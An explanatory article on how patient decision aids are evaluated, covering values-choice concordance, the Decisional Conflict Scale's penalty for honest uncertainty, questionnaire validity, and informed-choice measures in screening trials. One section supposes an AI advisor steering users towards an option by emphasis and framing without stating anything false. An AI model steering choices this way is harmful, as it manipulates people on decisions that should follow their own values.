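# Values-choice concordance and other measures of whether decision aids work

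## Decision aids and the problem of judging a choice with no right answer

A decision aid is a tool that sets out a person's options, with their benefits and harms, and helps the person see which of these matter most to them. It may be a leaflet, a website or a video. Most research on decision aids comes from medicine, where they help with choices such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for cancer. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, included 209 randomized trials, with 107,698 participants, and covered 71 decisions.

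A decision aid is harder to test than a drug because the choices it supports have no option that is right for everyone, so researchers cannot count how many patients chose correctly. They rely instead on indirect measures such as values-choice concordance, which is how well the option a patient chooses fits the values they have stated. Researchers also measure what patients know, how uncertain they feel and whether they later regret the choice.

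### One choice, two reasonable answers

In uncomplicated appendicitis, the appendix is inflamed but there is no abscess and the infection has not spread. Surgeons have treated it by removing the appendix for more than a century, but antibiotics are now an alternative. In *Antibiotic Therapy for Uncomplicated Acute Appendicitis*, Salminen, Salminen and colleagues (2026) followed up 530 adults who had been randomly assigned to open surgery or antibiotics at six Finnish hospitals between 2009 and 2012. Within ten years, 44.3% of the antibiotics group (112 of 253 patients) had their appendix removed. However, 27.4% of the surgery group had complications, compared with 8.5% of the antibiotics group. Quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups. The gap in complications is probably smaller today, since most surgeons now operate through keyhole incisions.

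The best treatment also depends on how a patient weighs an operation now against one later. Suppose someone rates the burden of an operation today as *s* and the burden of a later operation, usually after another bout of appendicitis, as *r*, and ignores everything else. Antibiotics are then the better choice when 0.443 × *r* is less than *s*, that is, when the later operation seems less than about 2.3 times as bad as one today. Given the same medical facts, a parent with no childcare this week may put the ratio at 1.5, and someone about to spend a year at sea may put it at 5. The parent should then choose antibiotics and the other person an operation now. A choice like this, in which the best option depends on the person's values as well as the facts, is called a preference-sensitive decision.

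Researchers can therefore learn little from counting who chose what. Flum and Davidson (2024), in *Patient-Provider Decision-Making Is Crucial for Patients with Appendicitis*, describe an online aid that their group built for this decision. Among users who answered a survey both before and after using it, the share favouring antibiotics rose from 14% to 21%. Some people who would have accepted surgery by default may have found a treatment that suited them better, or the presentation may have been slightly biased towards antibiotics, and the increase alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

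The results of treatment don't help much either. If 253 patients all chose antibiotics and fared as the Finnish group did, 141 would keep their appendix and 112 would lose it. They would all have taken the same bet on the same information, so it would be odd to say that 141 decided well and 112 badly. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) make this argument about health outcomes in general in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, and hold that a bet should be evaluated by its odds. They add that judging decisions by health outcomes often means applying one standard to every patient, such as that a longer life is always better, even though some patients would rather forgo chemotherapy than go through its side effects to live a little longer.

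People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked volunteers to rate medical decisions and monetary gambles, and they rated the same decision higher when it had ended well. The experiment on medical cases had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the cases with 692. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who were told the operation had succeeded rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average, while those told it had failed rated it 0.68.

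The gap also appeared among the roughly 44 participants who thought that outcomes should not count (1.71 against 0.96), though that is a small group. The difference between success and failure was larger when a physician had made the decision than when the patient had, with average ratings after failure of 0.45 and 0.90 respectively. Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario and told every participant the result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Either way, when researchers ask patients a year later whether they decided well, the answers will partly reflect how the operation went.

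### What a decision aid contains

At a minimum, the Cochrane reviewers require an aid to make the decision explicit, give evidence-based information about the options with their benefits and harms, and help people clarify their values for the features on which the options differ. Researchers often call features such as cost, risk and time in hospital "attributes".

*Appendicitis* (2024), a six-page decision aid from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, covers the choice between antibiotics and surgery. It opens with the two treatments and a warning that some patients need surgery within hours and have no real choice. A table then compares the treatments. About 60 in 100 people recover fully on antibiotics, and about 40 in 100 still need surgery within a year. After surgery, about 3 in 100 get a wound infection and about 2 in 100 an abscess. On the next page, readers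 rank five statements by how much each applies to them, including wanting to avoid surgery if possible and never wanting to have appendicitis again. They can also mark how close they are to a decision and write down what they like and dislike about each treatment.

Even the factual half of such an aid involves judgement. The surgery rate among the Finnish patients reached 44% after ten years, while Flum and Davidson put the rate at 25–30% within 90 days and as much as 50% after three to five years. Whoever writes the table has to decide which numbers to print, and new trials may make those numbers out of date.

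The ranking exercise is an example of values clarification, the process of sorting out what matters to a person in a given decision. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, use "values" broadly. The word covers feelings about a treatment, but also religious beliefs, family ties and the plain question of whether a course of treatment would fit around someone's job. They distinguish two ways of helping:

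- Implicit values clarification requires no activity from the user. The developer describes the options vividly enough for people to imagine living with them, or simply encourages people to think about what matters.
- Explicit values clarification requires the user to interact with something or someone, for instance a worksheet, a website or a person whose task is to draw out their values.

The German aid has both, since readers can imagine one to three days on a drip whether or not they use the ranking table. Witteman and colleagues list 13 kinds of explicit method. Some are simple, like a list of pros and cons, while others ask users to divide a fixed number of points among attributes, or to state how many years of life they would give up to avoid living in a certain state of health. In multicriteria decision analysis, users weight the attributes and a model calculates which option fits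 those weights best. The online aid from Flum and Davidson's group is somewhat similar, because it suggests a treatment based on the outcomes the user has put first, whereas the German aid leaves readers to work out which option fits their rankings.

Witteman and colleagues state that a fully rational choice need not always be the goal. Explicit methods record what the person said mattered, and without some such record nobody can check whether the choice fits the person's values.

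### The process and the choice

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration has tried to make all this measurable. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, date the collaboration to 2003 and describe its aim as a shared, evidence-based framework for developing and evaluating aids. The framework separates the quality of the decision process from the quality of the choice, which the field calls decision quality.

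Sepucha and colleagues describe a good decision process as one in which patients recognise that there is a decision to make, feel informed, feel clear about what matters most to them, discuss their goals with a clinician and take part in deciding. The two components of decision quality are whether patients are actually informed and whether their treatment matches what matters most to them.

Feeling informed thus counts towards the process, while being informed counts towards the choice. A patient can feel thoroughly informed and still believe that antibiotics cure everyone, so researchers have to test knowledge with factual questions rather than rely on the patient's own rating. A poor process can also end in a suitable choice, or the reverse. Someone who never heard of antibiotics may happen to get the operation that suits them. Someone else may think carefully, prefer antibiotics, and meet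 a surgeon who does not offer them.

The usual measures fit on this scheme as follows:

- Knowledge, which researchers test with factual questions about the options and their likely results, belongs to the quality of the choice.
- Decisional conflict is a person's reported uncertainty about what to choose, together with feeling uninformed, unclear about values or unsupported, and it belongs to the process.
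- Informed choice, meaning a choice that someone makes with adequate knowledge and in line with their attitude to the option, belongs to the quality of the choice and merges its two components into one verdict.
- Concordance is the other component of decision quality, and to work it out researchers elicit a person's values, note which option they took and calculate how well the two fit.
- Decision regret, the distress or remorse that people report after a decision, lies outside both halves of the scheme, although many trials include it.

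Researchers use some of these measures far more often than others. Of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined, 59 tested knowledge and 47 used the Decisional Conflict Scale, a standard questionnaire. Only 13 measured whether choices agreed with values, and their methods differed. Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 49 newer trials in *Are We Improving?* and found that 12 measured concordance. Concordance is the measure closest to the purpose of a decision aid, but it is among the least common, presumably because it is so much harder to construct than a knowledge quiz.

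### Reliable questionnaires and valid ones

Nearly all these measures are questionnaires, and two properties determine how far anyone should trust the scores.

Reliability is consistency. If people's views have not changed, they should get about the same score next week as today, and two raters who code the same conversation should agree. The items should also hang together, and for this researchers usually report a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with *k* items it is

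α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the total score).

When people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, total scores vary much more than they would if the items were unrelated, and alpha is close to 1.

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Trenaman and colleagues give the example of a 20-question test of knowledge about an enlarged prostate, used in an older trial. Its developers gave it to 12 urology nurses, who ought to know the subject, and to 167 patients. The nurses averaged 14.8 correct answers and the patients 5.6. That is decent evidence that the test measures knowledge, even though its alpha was a middling 0.68.

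The opposite case, a scale that gives consistent results but measures the wrong thing, is more worrying. Alpha is calculated only from people's answers, so a high value cannot show what those answers are about. In a trial on the choice between warfarin and aspirin, the Decisional Conflict Scale had an alpha of 0.92. One item on the scale reads "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me." The patient who thinks antibiotics cure everyone could agree with that and with all the items about feeling informed, and could give the same answers a week later. The scale may be a valid measure of how sure people feel, but the patient's score would not show whether they had chosen well.

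Composite scores can hide the same mistake. Sepucha and colleagues found trials that counted people as having made an informed choice if they passed a knowledge test, reported clear values and could name a preferred option. The trial researchers never compared people's preferences with their values.

Trial papers seldom help readers judge any of this. Among 109 measures of process or decision quality, Trenaman and colleagues found some report of reliability for 23% and of validity for 6%. They did not check publications earlier than the trial papers, so these figures reflect poor reporting and do not prove that the measures are poor. Reliability and validity are properties of the data from a particular group in a particular setting, but the figures suggest that they are commonly mistaken for fixed properties of a questionnaire. A scale that worked among patients deciding whether to take warfarin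 needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for people deciding whether to accept a job offer.

### Advice outside the clinic

People now ask language models whether to have an operation, change careers or leave a partner. Most of these decisions are preference-sensitive in the same way as the choice of treatment for appendicitis. A language model in this role, an AI advisor, can lay out the tradeoffs fairly, as a decision aid does, or present them in a way that favors one option without saying anything false.

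Flum and Davidson show how easily the wording of a risk can influence a choice. Some patients have a small stone in the appendix, which makes antibiotics less likely to work. A surgeon may see a 40% chance of needing an operation and not want to offer antibiotics, while the patient may see a 60% chance of avoiding one. The two numbers describe the same risk, but psychologists have long known that people play safe when they read about gains and take more risks when they read about losses. An advisor who always leads with one of the numbers is steering, which means influencing the choice through emphasis rather than through the facts or the patient's values.

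Human advisors tilt choices too. In a 2023 survey of 357 fellows of the American College of Surgeons, about a fifth worried that other surgeons would offer antibiotics selectively, on grounds such as a patient's insurance. A printed aid at least has a fixed text, which outsiders can check for balance and conflicts of interest, as the international standards cover both. A language model writes a new answer for each user, based on what that user has just written. This could make it better than any leaflet, because it can mention recovery time to someone who has forgotten to consider it. But reviewers then have no single text to approve, and a user who got a tilted answer may still feel well informed and quite certain.

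## The Decisional Conflict Scale and the penalty for honest uncertainty

The Decisional Conflict Scale is the usual measure of how informed and certain people feel. Annette O'Connor, a nursing researcher, introduced it in *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995), when researchers had no instrument for evaluating decision aids or working out what help a particular patient needed.

The concept of decisional conflict predates the scale. Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019), in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, trace it to the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who used the term to mean wanting both to accept an option and to turn it down. Nurses adopted it as a formal diagnosis in 1988. Janis and Mann also believed that people sometimes decide badly because they want quick relief from the stress of a hard choice, so it is a little odd that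 trials now treat that relief as a sign that an aid has worked.

O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people who were deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. Those who took it again two weeks later got similar scores (a correlation of 0.81), and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. The scores distinguished people with firm intentions, for or against, from people who were unsure, and people who had accepted or refused the vaccine from those who had put off the decision. But they correlated only weakly with scores on a knowledge test (−0.16), sharing less than 3% of their variance. Neither decision was especially hard, and O'Connor noted that the scale still needed validation with more difficult choices.

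### Sixteen statements and one score

In the standard version, people first tick the option they prefer, or "unsure", and this answer does not count towards the score. They then respond to 16 statements on a scale from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (4). O'Connor (1993), in *User Manual*, groups the statements into five subscales:

- Informed (three items) covers knowing the options, their benefits, and their risks and side effects.
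- Values clarity (three items) covers which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and whether the benefits or the risks matter more.
- Support (three items) covers having enough support, having enough advice and choosing without pressure.
- Uncertainty (three items) covers being clear about the best choice, feeling sure what to choose and finding the decision easy.
- Effective decision (four items) covers feeling that the choice is informed and shows what is important to the person, expecting to stick with it and being satisfied.

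The total score is the average of the 16 answers multiplied by 25, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). Researchers score each subscale the same way. According to O'Connor, people with totals below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead. Someone who answers "agree" to all 16 items scores exactly 25. *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* (2026), for example, still uses these cut-offs.

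O'Connor's manual labels the low end of the effective-decision subscale "good decision" and the high end "bad decision". These labels are misleading because the subscale's items are also about feelings.

SURE is a four-question version of the scale for everyday use in clinics. It asks whether people feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks of each option, are clear about which of these matter most to them, and have enough support and advice. Each "yes" scores one point, and a total below 4 indicates decisional conflict. Of 1,474 patients facing decisions about joints, backs, prostate cancer or breast cancer, about a third scored below 4. In all eight patient groups, patients answered "yes" least often to the question about feeling sure. Among the 204 men with prostate cancer, 96% said they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but only 59% felt sure which was best.

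When prostate cancer has not spread, no treatment is clearly the most effective, so a man can understand the options well and have good reason to be unsure. He would still screen positive for decisional conflict.

### How a tie scores

In the appendicitis example, antibiotics and surgery are about equally good for a patient who considers a later operation 2.3 times as bad as one today. Researchers call this state equipoise, and uncertainty is the right response to it. Clinical equipoise means that doctors have no grounds for preferring either treatment for patients in general. Even then, one treatment can be better for a particular patient, such as the parent with no childcare.

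Suppose the patient reads an aid that shows clearly that the options are tied. They agree (1 point each) with the 13 statements about information, values, support and the effectiveness of the decision, and disagree (3 points each) with the three about uncertainty. The total is 13 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 22, which gives a score of 22 / 16 × 25 = 34.4. Now suppose they instead read an aid that has the same facts but emphasizes the chance of avoiding an operation. They conclude that antibiotics are obviously best, agree with all 16 statements and score 25. The second aid looks better by 9.4 points, although the patient knows no more about the treatments and is now wrong about how close the choice is.

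The gap is larger when the questionnaire leaves out the four items on the effective-decision subscale, because the uncertainty items then make up a quarter of the total. Pozzar and colleagues point out that those four items are only for people who have already decided.

| Version | Aid that shows the tie | Aid that hides the tie |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 items | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| 12 items, for people who have not decided | 37.5 | 25.0 |
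| 13 items, without the uncertainty subscale | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| SURE (4 means no conflict) | 3 | 4 |

The score with the honest aid may be higher than 34.4. One of the values-clarity statements is about whether the benefits or the risks matter more, and a patient in equipoise may honestly answer that neither does. If the patient disagrees with that statement too, the 16-item score rises to 37.5.

Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018), in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, call the resulting incentive a "false clarity" bias. They drew on the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review, in which 63 of 105 trials used the scale. Across the 42 trials that the reviewers could pool, people who used an aid scored 7.2 points lower on average than people who had usual care. Hiding the tie therefore improves the example patient's score by more than an aid typically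 does.

The effect on a whole trial would be smaller, since most patients are probably not in equipoise. If a fifth of them were, the misleading aid would score about 1.9 points better than the honest one. A gap of 7.2 points would require 77% of patients to be in equipoise. But researchers also compare one aid with another, and O'Connor puts the usual difference in total score between aids at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 18 points, that is about 4 to 5 points, a gap the misleading aid could produce if half the patients were in equipoise. Chatbot trials that use the scale have the same problem, since a chatbot can make a close call sound certain as easily as a leaflet can.

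### Uncertainty in 20 trials

To see whether the uncertainty items matter in practice, Kaltoft and colleagues examined the 20 pooled trials that reported all five subscales. Uncertainty had the worst score of the five in 18 of the 20 groups that used an aid and in 12 of the 20 that had usual care. On average, the uncertainty score was 46% higher than the mean of the other four subscales with an aid and 22% higher without one.

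Kaltoft and colleagues conclude that including uncertainty makes aids look less effective than they are. For example, if the other four subscales averaged 30 with usual care and 22 with an aid, these ratios would put uncertainty at about 37 and 32. The aid would have lowered uncertainty by 4.5 points and the average of the other subscales by 8.

This does not establish that the remaining uncertainty was warranted, because the statements about uncertainty may be harder to agree with than the others. A person can know the side effects of chemotherapy without finding the decision easy. Pozzar and colleagues analysed answers that 473 men with localized prostate cancer gave before treatment in a trial of a decision aid. Uncertainty averaged 52, compared with 38 for feeling uninformed and 35 for unclear values. Kaltoft and colleagues also mention a study of genetic test results in which uncertainty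 was 41% above the other subscales both before and after patients saw the results. If an aid mainly teaches facts, the informed subscale will improve and uncertainty will be left as the worst of the five, whether or not the options are close.

In five of the trials, people who used the aid were more uncertain than people who did not, and in three of those five they also felt better informed. The aid may have shown them that the choice was closer than they had thought, or it may have confused them while making them feel informed. The scale cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a confused patient and a patient who finds the options evenly balanced can give identical answers. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since Kaltoft and colleagues counted only their direction. They regard the objection to the scale as conceptual and say that no empirical result bears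 on it.

They suggest that dropping the three items would deal with the problem of uncertainty. In the appendicitis example, both aids would then score 25, so an aid would no longer gain by hiding a tie, but it would still get no credit for revealing one.

### Symptoms and ingredients

Kaltoft and colleagues also object to how the items relate to what they measure, and this objection would remain even without the uncertainty items.

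In a questionnaire on depression, the questions about low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite supposedly all reflect one underlying condition, so the answers should rise and fall together and one question could stand in for another. Specialists in measurement call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the questions cover separate components that together make up what is being measured. Pain and poor mobility, for example, both reduce someone's quality of life, but a person can have either without the other, and a questionnaire that left out pain would measure something else. Kaltoft and colleagues argue that decision quality and decisional conflict both fit the formative model.

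O'Connor's own account gives them some support. She describes feeling uninformed, unclear about values and unsupported as factors that contribute to uncertainty, so the total score adds the causes of uncertainty to the uncertainty itself. *HELP — Heidelberg decision aid for lung cancer patients*, a trial protocol from Germany, treats the subscales as predictors of the total for a similar reason, and uses values clarity alone as the main outcome.

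The distinction matters for validating the scale, because Cronbach's alpha suits only a list of symptoms. Ingredients need not vary together. Pozzar and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.57 for the support subscale and took this as a reason to doubt its validity. But a man may have plenty of advice and also a brother pushing him towards surgery. On a formative view, differing answers to the items on advice and pressure are not a defect in the subscale.

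The total also depends on how much weight each component gets. The standard scoring counts all 16 items equally, which gives uncertainty 19% of the total, while SURE gives it 25%. Neither weight was based on asking patients. Kaltoft and colleagues want each patient to set the weights at the time of the decision, as in the MyDecisionQuality index, which two of them helped to develop.

This objection is less convincing than the one about false clarity. If every patient sets their own weights, two people who give identical answers can get different scores, and it is unclear what a trial average then means. Kaltoft and colleagues accept that, on their view, decision quality does not exist apart from the instrument that measures it, but many researchers will see this as a serious drawback.

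Others continue to validate the scale as a list of symptoms. *Measurement properties of the decisional conflict scale* (Naye, Sasseville and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,103 Canadians with chronic pain. The five-subscale model fitted the data well, but the subscales overlapped so much that the researchers recommend using only the total. High correlations don't show that the subscales are symptoms rather than ingredients, since ingredients can also be correlated, for example when a good doctor both informs and supports a patient. If trials report only the total, readers can no longer see whether an aid left people better informed but less sure, which is the pattern critics of the scale would look for.

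### Whether conflict should end in certainty

Researchers have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether decision aids should try to reduce decisional conflict. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, called this goal "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it. Vickers supported their position in a 2017 article that Kaltoft and colleagues quote. He argued that using conflict as an outcome assumes that it harms decisions, although thinking properly about the possible results and one's own goals may well increase it. For example, someone who believes that appendicitis always requires surgery has no choice to feel torn about until they learn that antibiotics are an alternative.

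In *Comment on: Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making*, Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) replied that conflict is acceptable on the way to a rational decision, but should be "a temporary state that eventually leads to certainty about the final choice". They said this certainty could come from a doctor's clear recommendation or from the patient's own careful thought. Kaltoft and colleagues took them to be denying that anyone can remain in equipoise after weighing all the evidence, and tacitly supporting giving patients more certainty than the facts warrant.

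That reading may be too harsh. Certainty about the final choice could just mean that the person has settled the matter. A patient can know that two treatments are equally good for them, pick antibiotics and stop worrying about it. There are practical reasons to want this, since an inflamed appendix will not wait for weeks of deliberation. O'Connor also cites an unpublished thesis that linked higher scores with trouble later on. With each unit of increase, people were 23 times more likely to delay their decision and five times more likely to express regret. (The unit is presumably a whole point on an older scoring from 1 to 5, which equals 25 points out of 100.)

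Still, the association does not show that lowering the score prevents regret. People delay close choices whichever questionnaire they fill in, and a patient who learns only after choosing that the options were nearly equal may regret the choice more.

The uncertainty items also don't measure whether someone has settled the matter. "I am clear about the best choice for me" is a statement about the options, and someone who knowingly chose between two equally good options should disagree with it. "I feel sure about what to choose" could refer either to the options or to the person's resolve. "This decision is easy for me to make" is about difficulty. A different subscale already has a better item for resolve, "I expect to stick with my decision". So even people who agree with Misra-Hebert and Kattan have little reason to keep the uncertainty subscale as a measure of success.

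A doctor's recommendation can help when the doctor knows facts the patient doesn't, or understands what the patient cares about. When two treatments are truly tied, it can end the deliberation, but it can't make the recommended treatment better than the other. If the patient then reports being clear about the best choice, the doctor has produced the same false clarity as the slanted aid.

Some people ought to be uncertain for reasons that no aid could remove. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, a review of decisions that people make on behalf of others, describes a study in which proxies for intensive care patients scored higher on uncertainty than on any other subscale. They had to judge what would be right for someone else, and confident answers would arguably have been more worrying. O'Connor's manual attributes part of decisional conflict to the difficulty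 of the decision and says aids should reduce only the part that comes from feeling uninformed, unclear or unsupported, but the score does not separate the two.

### When researchers ask

If conflict is a stage that people pass through, a score means little unless readers know when in the decision process it was measured. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019) covered 394 articles and found that most did not report this timing. A score of 35 might come from a patient who is still deciding about surgery, which is no cause for concern, or from one who agreed to it last month.

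Garvelink, Boland and Klein (2019), in *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions*, reviewed scores from 253 studies. For treatment decisions, scores averaged about 30 at the outset. They fell after people used an aid or similar support, but at more than six months they had either stayed the same or risen again. A trial that measures conflict straight after the aid may therefore record an improvement that doesn't last. The review compared different studies with different patients, so it cannot show how conflict changes in any one person.

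Measuring conflict later can make it hard to separate from regret. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* (2026) surveyed cancer patients who had received a device for delivering drugs into a vein. Patients with more conflict had more regret, but they filled in both questionnaires at the same time, after doctors had put the device in. The researchers warn that the two measures may overlap, especially on the conflict scale's uncertainty and effective-decision subscales. A patient whose device keeps causing trouble could report doubts on both questionnaires, even if the choice seemed clear at the time.

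### A kidney trial with scores near zero

The scale is also poor at detecting benefit when scores are already very low. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* (Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues, 2026) tested an online aid at two hospitals in Singapore, with patients aged 70 or over whose kidneys were failing. The usual counselling concentrated on types of dialysis and on transplants, while the aid gave equal weight to conservative management, which controls symptoms without dialysis. This is a serious option at that age, because dialysis prolongs life very little for people over 75 and means more time in hospital.

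The trial was not randomized. Ozdemir and colleagues recruited 52 patients for the usual counselling in 2021 and 2022, and 23 for counselling with the aid in 2023 and 2024. The average decisional conflict score fell from 56.6 to 9.9 in the first group and from 43.5 to 9.4 in the second. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the aid made no difference to the total score.

An average near 10 means that patients strongly agreed with most of the statements. Ozdemir and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, so the aid would have had to bring the average below 3. Researchers call it a floor effect when many people get the best possible score, and Naye and colleagues set the threshold at 15% of respondents. They found no floor effect in the total scores of people with chronic pain, but they asked about the hardest decision in each person's care. The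 Singapore averages do not prove a floor effect by that definition, but they left the aid very little room to improve on an already thorough session with a counsellor.

On the uncertainty subscale, patients who had used the aid scored 6.5 points worse than the others after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11.2). Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that the aid presented them with two very different options, dialysis or no dialysis, while the others were mostly choosing between kinds of dialysis. If so, the aid got a worse score because its users had good reason to be uncertain.

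This trial alone, however, is weak evidence that the aid made anyone less certain. Without the adjustment, the estimate favoured the aid by 8.7 points, though it was not statistically significant. The two groups had started 13 points apart on the total score, the aid group was small, and uncertainty was one of several subscales that Ozdemir and colleagues tested.

Other results suggest that the aid did change how patients saw their options. Awareness of conservative management rose more with the aid than without it (82.6% against 69.2%), and patients who used the aid were less likely to start dialysis within six months (adjusted odds ratio 0.21, with a wide confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.99). These results don't show that the choices suited the patients. But patients who received the usual counselling also averaged below 10 on the scale, after sessions that gave little attention to one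 of their real alternatives. An aid or a counsellor can produce false clarity by leaving out an option, even without slanting the information they give.

### Measuring clarity from choices

*An Objective Measure of Decisional Clarity to Assess Decision Aid Effectiveness* (Witt, 2022) proposes a measure for these situations, in which the options are in equipoise and no answer is correct. It calculates how clear people are about a choice from the decisions they make, rather than from what they say about their own certainty. Witt tested it on 131 college-aged students who made hypothetical choices between two treatments for depression and anxiety, with varying benefits and harms. The students saw this information either as numbers alone or with an icon array, a grid of small symbols that shows how many people out of 100 a treatment would help or harm. Decisional clarity was better with the icon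 arrays.

A measure based on choices can in principle distinguish a tie between options from confusion, provided that each person makes many choices. For example, the patient with the ratio of 2.3 should choose antibiotics if the chance that they will fail and a later operation will follow is 20%, and an operation now if it is 70%. Near 44%, either choice is reasonable. Someone who understands the numbers will switch fairly sharply around that point, while someone who doesn't will sometimes choose antibiotics at 70% and surgery at 20%. The patient's hesitation at 44% would have little effect on a score based on the whole pattern of choices, but it could worsen their score on the Decisional Conflict Scale by 9.4 points.

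Real patients, though, make one choice with one set of odds, and a single choice cannot show a pattern. A clinic could first ask them to work through a series of hypothetical variations, but a sick person may not have the patience. Students who will never take the treatments may choose differently from people who must.

Low clarity can also be hard to interpret. Witt found lower clarity when money was relevant to the decision and when the benefits were more probable, and suggests that these factors may cloud people's judgement. But cost is a legitimate concern. A student weighing relief from depression against a bill they can barely afford may hesitate because the cost makes the options more evenly matched. An aid that left out the price would then improve their clarity score.

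Slanted advice could also improve the score. If an aid keeps stressing the chance of avoiding an operation, readers may adopt the rule of always choosing antibiotics and apply it without error. Their choices would look as clear as those of patients who dread surgery above everything else. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need a record of what each person cared about before reading the aid.

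## The informed-choice index in trials of cancer screening

Unlike the Decisional Conflict Scale, which records whether people feel informed, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice tests what they know. It also compares their attitude towards an option with what they do. The psychologists Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie published it in 2001 for use in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. Cancer researchers later adopted it to find out whether people who accept or refuse a screening test understand what the test can do.

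### Eight kinds of choice

The index combines a test of factual knowledge, a short attitude scale and a record of whether the person took the screening test. Researchers divide each measure into two categories, which gives eight kinds of choice.

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Took the test | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Adequate | Negative | No | Yes |
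| Adequate | Positive | No | No |
| Adequate | Negative | Yes | No |
| Inadequate | Positive | Yes | No |
| Inadequate | Negative | No | No |
| Inadequate | Positive | No | No |
| Inadequate | Negative | Yes | No |

Only two of the eight combinations count as informed choices because the definition requires both knowledge and a match between attitude and action. Someone who understands a test and approves of it but never gets round to taking it hasn't acted on their attitude. Someone who likes the test and takes it, but wrongly believes that it finds every cancer, is acting on an attitude that rests partly on a mistake.

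Michie and colleagues tested the index on 225 pregnant women at two British hospitals in *The multi-dimensional measure of informed choice* (2002). Cronbach's alpha was 0.68 for the knowledge scale and 0.78 for attitude, according to *Choosing between Higher and Lower Resolution Microarrays*, a later study of prenatal genetic tests. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (2026), a review of reviews, describes the index as less widely validated than the Decisional Conflict Scale. However, it is popular in reproductive screening, where 17 of the 33 studies in one review used it.

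### Where to draw the line on knowledge

If a pregnant woman answers 5 of 8 knowledge questions correctly, has a positive attitude to the screening test and takes it, her choice counts as informed under Michie and colleagues' cutoff, which is the scale's midpoint of 4.5. If another team instead required a score at or above its sample median, and that median was 6, the same choice would count as uninformed.

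With a median cut, whether a participant's knowledge counts as "adequate" also depends on how the other participants scored. If a better leaflet raised everyone's score by one point, the median would rise equally, and the share of people with "adequate" knowledge would not change.

Researchers have set different cutoffs for adequate knowledge. The study of prenatal genetic tests required 5 correct answers out of 7, a deliberately strict standard for a controversial choice. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, an Italian trial protocol, required 8 out of 13. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a protocol for a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, sets the cutoff at the score that the top 30% of patients reach at the start of the trial. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*,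 a Danish study, used no cutoff. It reported knowledge and attitudes as continuous scores and did not calculate an overall figure for informed choice.

An arbitrary cutoff matters less when researchers only compare two groups, because the same cutoff applies to both. Even then, the size of the difference can depend heavily on which questions the researchers include.

### Two trials in New South Wales

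Mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, but it also finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, which is called overdetection. Doctors treat these cancers because they cannot tell which ones are harmless. In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of telling women about this. They recruited 879 women aged 48 to 50 who had not had a mammogram in the past two years and had no strong family history of breast cancer. Half received a decision aid that covered deaths prevented, false positives and overdetection, and the other half received the same aid without the material on overdetection. Interviewers telephoned about three weeks later, and neither they nor the women knew who had which version. The trial therefore measured the effect of the overdetection material alone, and it scored informed choice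 using women's screening intentions.

An earlier trial in the same state measured actual behaviour. In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (2010), Smith, Trevena and colleagues enrolled 572 adults aged 55 to 64 with little formal education and posted everyone a kit that tests for hidden blood in the stool. Two groups also received a decision aid with a DVD, and one of these groups received a list of questions to ask a doctor. A control group received the government's standard booklet. The aid showed the results of screening in diagrams of 1,000 people, while the booklet said that regular testing could cut the risk of dying from bowel cancer by up to a third. Smith and colleagues asked about knowledge and attitudes by telephone after two weeks and checked laboratory records after three months to see who had returned the test. They combined the two groups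 that received the aid because their results were similar.

| | Breast: overdetection included | Breast: overdetection left out | Bowel: decision aid | Bowel: government booklet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | 29% | 17% | 56% | 19% |
| Positive attitude | 69% | 83% | 51% | 65% |
| Intended to be screened (breast) or returned the test (bowel) | 74% | 87% | 59% | 75% |
| Informed choice | 24% | 15% | 34% | 12% |

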